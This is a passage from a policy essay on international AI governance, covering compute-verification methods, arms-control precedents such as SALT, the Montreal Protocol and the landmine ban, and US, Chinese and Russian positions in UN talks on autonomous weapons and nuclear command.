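|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Models and code, if the protection fails | Some on sale, but none that two rivals could both trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Models and data, unless a trusted device analyses the traffic | Designs only |
| Power meters and reruns of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Work schedules, and the code and data used in the rerun | Technical problems unsolved |
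| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Anything the staff know | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Whether hidden data centres exist | Location, size and power use | In use, but can miss small sites |

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips and declares the work they did over 30 days. The chips had 600,000 chip-days available. If the declared training runs account for 450,000, inspectors need an explanation for the other 150,000. Power meters would show whether the chips were idle. To check that the declared runs were real, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of them on a separate set of computers that both governments trust, and compare the results. The company would have to hand over its code and data for this, so the check is workable only if those computers can keep them confidential.

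Chips could instead produce signed reports about themselves, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign its reports. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The guarantee fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles its keys. The leading makers of such chips are American, so Beijing would be relying on American companies for evidence about Chinese laboratories. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the approach still needs research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors could rely on it.

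*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this dependence. Both sides would vet a "Secure Gateway Device" that records the traffic of a group of chips, whoever made them. The design is still only schematic, and the records would show what the chips exchanged but would not settle whether the work was allowed. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let inspectors slow the connections between chips so that they could run existing models but not easily train large new ones. Inspectors might then need to see less of the work itself, but the data centre would be less useful to its owner.

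None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focus on declared sites. They think tracking new chips is feasible, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers using public sources have located the data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

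Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 of these chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is more than outsiders estimate OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. A government could probably not hide the training of today's largest models at a site this small, but it could hide training on the scale of GPT-4.

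Researchers disagree somewhat about how close verification is to working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that it is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, given substantial political will and some help from the monitored countries. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the methods based on chips and external devices until much more research is done. The second view seems safer, since nobody has yet tested a full system against a government trying to cheat. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project to foreigners would run a terrible risk.

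The test-ban talks suggest how to divide the work. Engineers could report, for example, that a system would detect an undeclared run on 20,000 chips within a month four times out of five, and list what else the inspectors would learn. Presidents and their diplomats would then decide whether that was good enough. Daley adds that a government should be able to check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He warns that AI makes this harder, because newer models may let an analyst extract more from old records. A government that fears this will give inspectors less, and opponents of the agreement will then say that nobody can verify it.

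### The multiple-warhead problem

Even a well-verified rule may be out of date within a year. Sceptics often compare AI with the multiple-warhead missile, which made the limits in SALT I much less useful. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States went on to deploy 550 Minuteman III missiles, each with three warheads that could hit separate targets, for a total of 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union first tested such weapons in 1973 and later put up to ten warheads on its largest missiles.

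But the negotiators had noticed multiple warheads in time. The United States had been testing them since 1968 and began to deploy them in June 1970, during the talks. In the spring of 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspection, which the Soviets were sure to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let them catch up on testing. Each government proposed a ban that would hurt the other more. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with these missiles would be like. Faster negotiation would have helped only if the United States had been willing to give up its lead.

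AI can advance quickly enough to change what a rule means in practice while its text stays the same. Suppose two governments agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after one year a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations would be as dangerous as the runs the negotiators had in mind. The undetected 10-megawatt site could complete such a run in 100 days. Developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the rule would not cover this.

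### A standing commission for AI

In 1972 the American and Soviet governments set up a small body to handle disputes and changes, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. It worked out how each side would dismantle old weapons and prove it had done so, and it heard complaints in private. When the Americans asked about unexplained new silos, the Soviets said they were for launch control, and the Americans eventually accepted this. The Soviets complained that shelters over Minuteman silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

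The commission worked as long as both governments wanted to settle disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences prohibited one. The commission failed to resolve the issue for years, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. Its successors had the same weakness. Wasil and colleagues describe the commissions under the later START treaties, where diplomats, officers and technical experts met in confidence and decided everything by consensus. As of January 2023, Russia had not met the United States in the current commission since October 2021.

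An equivalent body for AI would have to meet more than twice a year, perhaps monthly, with special sessions when either side asked. Its engineers would need to know how frontier laboratories work, and each government would need legal power to get answers from its companies. Diplomats would still be essential, because a complaint about a power reading can easily turn into an accusation of bad faith.

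The commission would also need authority to change the thresholds. If every change needed Senate approval, the rule would always be out of date. The governments could let the commission adjust thresholds within agreed bounds, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten existing limits without a new treaty. They should also plan for deadlock. If the commission works by consensus and cannot agree, the old threshold stays, which favors whichever side benefits from an outdated one. An agreement could instead lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless both sides voted to stop. Washington and Beijing would find this hard to accept, since neither could know in advance what it was giving up. A rule requiring only a declaration would be easier to put on such a schedule than a cap on what each side may build.

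Technical work can start before any of this is agreed. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their methods later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force. AI negotiators cannot wait that long, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national exercises or in unofficial talks. For instance, American and Chinese engineers might monitor a few hundred older chips running a model anyone can download, while a second team tries to hide a training run among the permitted work. They would learn how often the monitors were fooled, without either country having to reveal secrets.

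## Negotiating among many states

Most of the talks described so far had two parties. When nearly two hundred states negotiate, the number of parties is itself an obstacle. 190 delegations form 17,955 possible pairs, and if each delegation speaks for five minutes about one article, one round of comments takes almost 16 hours.

States manage large negotiations by forming blocs, such as the European Union, the African Group and the Group of 77, which now has more than 130 developing countries. The members of a bloc work out a position in private and choose a few diplomats to speak for them. This saves time, but the speakers cannot easily concede anything without consulting every member again.

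A chair, usually an ambassador from a small or medium-sized country, combines the delegations' proposals into a single draft text. A delegation that dislikes a sentence then has to suggest a better one and find support for it, rather than submit a rival treaty. The chair decides what goes into the next draft, and so needs to know which objections are serious and which are only for the record.

The result also depends on how the conference makes decisions. If it votes, a majority can adopt a strong text, but it cannot make the outvoted states join. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a decision, so the text has to be acceptable to the most reluctant government. Some chairs apply the rule loosely. At the Cancún climate conference of 2010, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared a consensus while Bolivia was still objecting. In the talks on autonomous weapons, a single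 objection is enough to block a decision.

### A cost model at the Law of the Sea talks

About 160 states took part in the UN conference on the law of the sea, which lasted from 1973 to 1982. One of the hardest subjects was mining nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The General Assembly had declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and developing countries wanted companies that mined it to pay a new international authority. Nobody had yet mined there commercially, so nobody knew how much the companies could afford.

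In 1978 Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, began chairing the group that negotiated these payments. Few of the delegates knew much about financing a mine. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a computer model of a seabed mining project. The model calculated a company's yearly return from the costs, the metal prices and a proposed set of fees. Developing countries had reason to be suspicious because the US government had paid for the work. Quaker and Methodist groups therefore hosted sessions away from the conference, where delegates could question the MIT team about its assumptions. James Sebenius, who worked on the American delegation, tells the story in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984).

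Delegates learned from the model how much the timing of a payment mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority asks for $50 million before mining starts. A company that needs a return of 15 per cent a year would rather pay anything up to $202 million ten years later. If the authority can earn 5 per cent a year on its money, it should prefer anything above $81 million at that point to the early fee. Both gain if they replace the early fee with a later payment between those two figures. Delegates who had asked for large early fees could see that these might prevent any mining, and delegates from industrial countries could no longer claim that every substantial payment would do so.

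Under the terms Koh's group worked out, a company would pay $500,000 to apply and at least $1 million a year after that. Once it was producing, it could choose to pay either a charge that rose over time from 5 to 12 per cent of the value of its metals, or a smaller charge plus a share of its mining profits, between 35 and 70 per cent, with higher rates for more profitable mines. Optimists and pessimists could both accept the second option because the payment depended on what the mine actually earned.

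Koh could not win over the Reagan administration, which objected to other parts of the seabed rules, including compulsory transfers of technology and limits on production. The United States insisted on a vote, and in April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States was one of the four against. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules to suit the industrial countries and dropped most of the payment terms. Many of those countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. A trusted calculation had helped delegates who wanted a deal and were unsure of the facts, but it did not persuade a new government that opposed the deal.

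### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and delegates met in Montreal in September 1987 to limit CFCs before scientists had confirmed what caused it.

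Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who ran the UN's environment programme, kept this uncertainty from stopping the talks. In April 1987 researchers from several countries tested the same proposed limits in different computer models. The models gave different estimates of how much ozone the world would lose, but all of them predicted some loss without strong controls. Tolba then met privately with the heads of the most important delegations and gave them his own draft to argue over.

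Richard Benedick, the career diplomat who led the American delegation, also had to negotiate in Washington. Some officials wanted a much weaker agreement, and newspapers reported that the interior secretary had suggested people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan sided with the State Department that June. Benedick wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, preferred to cap production. They settled on a freeze followed by a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century. Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) remains the best-known account, though he naturally gives American diplomacy a large role.

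Several other provisions made the deal acceptable to reluctant states. Japan's electronics industry depended on CFC-113, so the negotiators limited the total damage from all CFCs and let each country choose which to cut. Each tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11, the standard gas. A country that used 100 tonnes of each had a total of 180 and had to cut it to 90, which it could do by giving up CFC-11 and keeping all its CFC-113.

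Members of the Montreal Protocol promised to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop buying products that contained them. A country that stayed out to protect its refrigerator industry would lose many of its customers. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, and both soon did.

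The clause on tightening the limits dealt with the uncertainty. If members could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them could vote to cut a listed gas faster, provided they accounted for at least half of the members' total use. The decision would bind even those who voted against it. In practice, members have always agreed by consensus. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved the date to 1996.

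All this was easier because industry expected to have substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, thought it could sell replacement chemicals within several years if governments gave it a reason to invest, and CFCs were a small part of its business. No similar replacement exists for a frontier model. Another gas could keep food cold, but a bank that wants an AI model to find holes in its software needs the same ability that a criminal would use to break in. Specialised AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have no other business, though Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising.

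The payoffs were also better. The economist Scott Barrett, using figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency, shows that the United States expected to gain more than $1.3 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. A government can likewise benefit from keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch whatever its rival does. Few people in Washington or Beijing believe their country would benefit from holding back frontier AI if the other did not.

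### Leaving the room over landmines

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and works by adding protocols on particular weapons. In May 1996 its members tightened the protocol on landmines. They decided by consensus, and the largest military powers wanted to keep the mines, so they did not ban them.

That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to come back within 14 months and sign a ban. Austria supplied a draft. Governments that supported the aim negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority overrule the rest. The United States took part and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and permission to keep some mines that protected anti-tank mines. The others refused, and the United States withdrew. In December, 122 states signed.

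The United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty, but it still had a large effect. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in mines almost stopped. Under President Obama, American forces gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea. But the treaty's effect depended partly on how safe its members felt. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five NATO members near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided they might need mines, and all had left by February 2026.

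Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have considered the same route for years. In 2021, when another CCW conference failed to start treaty negotiations, diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) warned that a ban would achieve little if the countries making such weapons did not join. That is too pessimistic about landmines, but autonomous weapons are harder to identify. Anyone can recognise and photograph a mine, whereas a drone that requires its operator's approval to fire may need only a software update to fire without it.

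### A draft text on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces the UN's interest in these weapons to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, its investigator on unlawful killings. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members held informal meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all members and, despite its name, consists of national delegations.

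In 2023 the members told the group to write the elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, known as the rolling text because he revised it after each session. He proposed to prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully and to regulate the others. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, his plan for the last year was to skip the opening speeches, take comments on each section of the draft, and then ask delegations to work on the passages where they still disagreed. He urged them not to bring new ideas.

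This brought most states closer together. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reports that the number passed 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

The resistance came on the last day of the final session, in September 2026, when American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Each of the two countries had brought about ten legal experts, almost double the number in many other delegations. UN staff had switched off the cameras, and observers had been asked to leave. A small mission with one tired lawyer is at a disadvantage in such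 a session, whatever its government's position.

The group removed a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack, along with the words "predictable" and "reliable". It also dropped traceability, which would help investigators find out after a bad strike how the system had picked its target. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the report now refers only to the laws of war, while the earlier wording covered all international law, including the human rights law that governs police. But the group kept a description of the weapons and a statement that the law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, thought this was enough to start negotiating from.

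### What the three powers want

Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines to new law. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, and that good testing and training will do more than a new ban. This argument is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if American diplomats had not removed the references to reliability.

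Russia also defends the forum, and in October 2025 its Foreign Ministry (2025) called the CCW expert group the best place to discuss military AI. Russia can block any decision there. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers, so the delegates had to meet informally, as Varella (2024) explains in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

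China says it supports a binding agreement, but its definition of the weapons leaves very little to ban. In a paper of 2018, its delegation listed five features of an unacceptable system:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point once it is running.
- Nobody can stop it after it starts.
- It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
- It can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

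If a ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, a drone that hunts tanks by itself is acceptable as long as someone can recall it. No sensible general would buy a weapon that nobody can stop, so China could sign such a ban without changing its plans. A later Chinese paper said that other autonomous weapons are acceptable if people can control them. This position lets Beijing support the developing countries that want a treaty while the People's Liberation Army continues its work on autonomous weapons.

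### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

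At the start of the conference, Russia objected to the usual practice of letting observer organisations speak, as Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* had predicted. The dispute blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal that week.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* describes how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could explain. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument that would probably be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still said that states would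 negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the prohibitions had gone, and the text said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. He may have been telling the truth, or using the small win-set that Putnam describes. The other delegates could not find out which overnight, and they kept making concessions that he may have had no authority to accept.

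Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold blames both countries. According to the Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians deliberately wasted time while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, because Washington did not want a binding treaty either but had no need to obstruct the meeting while Moscow was doing so. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at their meetings in Shenzhen that week, but they did not offer to put it into law.

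The same report says China, Ukraine and Iran were ready to support a new protocol. China risked little by taking this position, since it could expect Russia to block the protocol and could fall back on its own definition. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement. The division was therefore not simply between the great powers and everyone else.

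The final decision gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) complained of two more years of delay. The campaigners have the better case because, although the mandate permits a treaty, the experts must still decide by consensus, and nobody has given Russia a reason to behave differently in 2028.

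### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions are recommendations, so a government that loses a vote does not have to change anything. Delegates vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member, and usually again in the full Assembly some weeks later.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Known positions |
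|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia against, China abstained |
| Assembly, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia against |
| Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | US and Russia against |
| Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | US and Russia against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | US and Russia against |

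The figures for 2023 come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, those for 2024 from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and those for 2026 from Løvold.

The number of supporters hardly changed, but the request became stronger. In 2023 the Assembly asked for a report, and in 2026 the First Committee called on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States supported the first of these resolutions and opposed the last, as did Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China did not vote against any of the five.

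The vote on nuclear command shows how a vote against a resolution can be misread. Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution, though they had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It demanded human oversight of all nuclear command and communications systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Nuclear-armed states often reject texts that treat their arsenals as temporary, so the three votes do not mean that these countries want a machine to decide on a launch.

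### Voluntary declarations

Governments that could not agree on law have also tried voluntary texts. States that endorse the American-drafted Political Declaration of 2023 are expected to review new systems for legality, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Most of the endorsing states are American allies and partners in Europe and Asia, but a few others, such as Morocco and Liberia, have also endorsed it. India, Brazil, China and Russia have not.

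The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. The total for the third is a count of the names on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Text | States | US | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 55 | Yes | No | No |
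| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

China accepted the first REAIM text, which was very general, but declined the second, which was more specific and mentioned human control of nuclear weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the third text there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Other governments signed later. The third text's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit.

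These principles are modest, and many armies already follow most of them. Their value depends on officials using them after states endorse them, for example to compare how two armies test a targeting system before buying it. The endorsing states can still make such comparisons without Washington, but they will learn less because the American armed forces have more experience with these systems than most of theirs do.

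### The UN dialogue and China's organisation

In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies without a vote, both covering only civilian uses of AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

The panel could eventually give delegates estimates about AI that no single government controls, as the MIT team did for seabed mining. But Koh's delegates had a narrow question and could change the team's assumptions themselves. A general report on AI's risks and benefits would not help delegates choose between two drafts of a rule.

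Developing countries have a particular interest in the Dialogue because they had no part in many earlier discussions among rich states. Dwan says governments in the developing world see AI's risks differently from the few countries that lead its development. A minister whose country has few data centres may worry more about being left behind than about a frontier model escaping its developers' control. Two resolutions from 2024 suggest how to get both groups to agree. The United States sponsored one on safe AI, China sponsored one on helping poorer countries use AI, and each supported the other's. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, although neither obliged anyone to do much.

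The United States has since become more hostile to the UN's work on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected all efforts to bring AI under "centralized control and global governance". In early 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American officials have good reason to worry that a UN body would be slow, and that governments with heavy censorship would help to write its rules. But the Dialogue has no power to regulate anyone, and opposing it mostly gives China more time with the other delegations.

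China presents its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, and has offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Basu found that developing countries have been slow to endorse it. American resistance may not be the reason. In 2015 Washington discouraged its allies from joining the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but Britain, Germany and dozens of other countries joined because they expected contracts and loans. Beijing would have to offer something similar, perhaps cheap computing power. Washington's main response is also commercial, since the administration wants to sell other countries complete packages of American chips, models and software.

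### Broad texts and narrow ones

Supporters of a strong treaty on autonomous weapons now have to choose between getting one with more than a hundred states but without the main military powers, and accepting a weaker text that those powers might sign. The strong treaty looks better. Many countries can build or buy armed drones, so it could affect a large part of the market even if the United States, Russia and China stayed out. It would also give American allies a reason to ask how American systems choose their targets before operating alongside them. The weaker text on offer could be worse than none, because if everyone adopted China's five conditions, governments could point to a ban while still deploying almost any weapon they liked.

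The broad text would still have serious limits. Russia would be free to use autonomous drones against members, and some would leave as a result, as Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty. Members would also struggle to show that a neighbour had cheated, since a compliant weapon may differ from a banned one by a few lines of code.

For frontier models, a narrow agreement that includes the United States and China is worth more than a broad treaty without them. Only a few countries can train these models, and those two are far ahead of the rest. A treaty that bound 150 other governments to test the models would apply to almost nobody who makes them. Other countries could join the narrow agreement later, roughly as they did with the Montreal Protocol. The protocol could enter into force only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of CFCs had joined, so no government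 had to act while the big producers stayed out. An agreement on frontier models could have a similar condition based on computing power.

Supporters of an autonomous-weapons treaty could also prepare better for 2028. In November 2026 they had no agreed plan for leaving the CCW, so Russia risked nothing by refusing each new draft. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters had a complete text ready, so they could take it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The majority in Geneva could use the two years of talks to write a complete treaty, including prohibitions, and to announce in advance where they will take the text if one state blocks consensus.

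## Russia and bargaining among three powers

Russia can block a conference in Geneva, but it is not part of the AI talks between the United States and China. Those two countries lead in AI and could limit frontier models without Russia for now, but a rule on nuclear command that excluded Russia would leave out almost half of the three countries' warheads.

### The case for starting with China

Russia trains no models near the frontier, so a Russian promise to test such models before release would not change what Russia does or make anyone safer. Russia would also bring its own demands, above all on sanctions and Ukraine, and could delay a text that the United States and China had accepted.

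Inviting Russia to the AI talks would itself be a concession. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, says that Putin "gained credibility and escape from pariah status" from the three-way meeting in Shenzhen. If Washington invites Russia without getting anything in return, it cannot trade the invitation for something later.

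The United States and China could also restrain Russia through an agreement that Russia does not sign. Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, so the Russian army can run these models without training its own. If the United States and China agreed to stop their developers from publishing the most dangerous models, Russia would lose access to new ones but keep the copies it already had.

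The 1963 nuclear test ban is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having because the three original parties had carried out the great majority of atmospheric tests.

### The case for including Moscow

The argument for including Russia is strongest on nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 warheads, and China more than 600, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. A promise between Trump and Xi would not protect Americans if Russian software mistook a satellite fault for an attack and Russia launched its missiles.

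Russia also knows more than the United States or China about using AI in a large war. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers have written software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and choose targets by itself, using an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board.

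Americans could learn much of this from Ukraine instead, although the Associated Press reports that relations between Washington and Kyiv have worsened sharply. But a rule on such drones would affect the Russian army only if Russia agreed to it, and while the war continues, Moscow is very unlikely to give up a weapon that works despite jamming.

It therefore makes sense to keep the talks on frontier models bilateral and to include Russia in the much narrower talks on nuclear command. Talks on battlefield drones will probably have to wait.

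### What Russia has promised about nuclear launch

Russia has made no known public commitment comparable to the one the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, or to the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024. The State Department invited Russia to match the Western commitment, but Russia did not do so.

Two texts that Russia has endorsed come fairly close to a commitment to human control over the use of weapons. The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and therefore to a human, but it does not address AI, and Putin can rewrite it whenever he likes. In 2019, Russia joined a consensus in Geneva on principles for autonomous weapons, under which humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. Responsibility is weaker than control, because a court can hold a general responsible for an attack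 that he had no chance to stop.

Putin has spoken about the danger more vividly than either Trump or Xi. On 1 October 2026, at the Valdai forum, an annual conference in Russia, he told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov correctly suspected a fault. According to 72news.ru's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году* (2026), Putin said that any algorithm would have treated the signal as grounds for a retaliatory strike. He called the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival.

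He overstated the case a little. Petrov's job was to report attacks to his superiors, who would have decided what to do. Petrov later said he doubted the alarm partly because nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a rule that a programmer could write into software. Still, the story is a good argument for human judgment, and an American diplomat could reasonably ask why Russia will not put that conclusion in writing.

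One possible reason is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter looks for signs of nuclear explosions and checks whether the high command still answers. If the high command does not answer, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

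If those accounts are right, Russia could accept the Lima sentence without changing anything, because people in the bunker would still decide. But Moscow may want its rivals to be unsure how automatic the system is. During a quarrel with Trump in July 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev publicly alluded to it by its nickname, the "Dead Hand". Promising human control would make such threats slightly less frightening.

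Putin's other remarks on AI are mostly about dependence on foreign technology. At a Moscow conference in November 2026, he said that Russia must not end up in a position where others can press a button "and everything stops working", according to the Russian news site 360.ru. If Russia joined AI talks, it would probably ask for access to chips and for protection against foreign suppliers switching off its systems, neither of which the Biden-Xi sentence provides.

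### Why three is harder than two

Two governments that each insist on being at least as strong as the other can agree on equal forces. If three governments, with forces *a*, *b* and *c*, each insist on matching the other two combined, they need *a* ≥ *b* + *c*, *b* ≥ *a* + *c* and *c* ≥ *a* + *b*. Adding these inequalities gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is possible only if all three have no forces.

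Even if the three countries had equal forces, each would have only half as much as the other two together. Any three-way limit therefore requires at least one government to trust that the other two will not combine against it. American planners worry about fighting Russia and China at once. Russia counts British and French missiles alongside American ones, as it did in Nitze's time, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russian officials have pushed to include both countries in any multilateral arms-control talks. Including them would raise the number of pairs of governments in the negotiation from three to ten.

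The weakest country also resists any freeze at the present level, because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. Russia is the weakest of the three in computing power for AI. An equal ceiling set above what the leaders now have would leave Russia room to grow, but it would not restrain any country until that country reached it.

### Ratios and codebreakers in Washington

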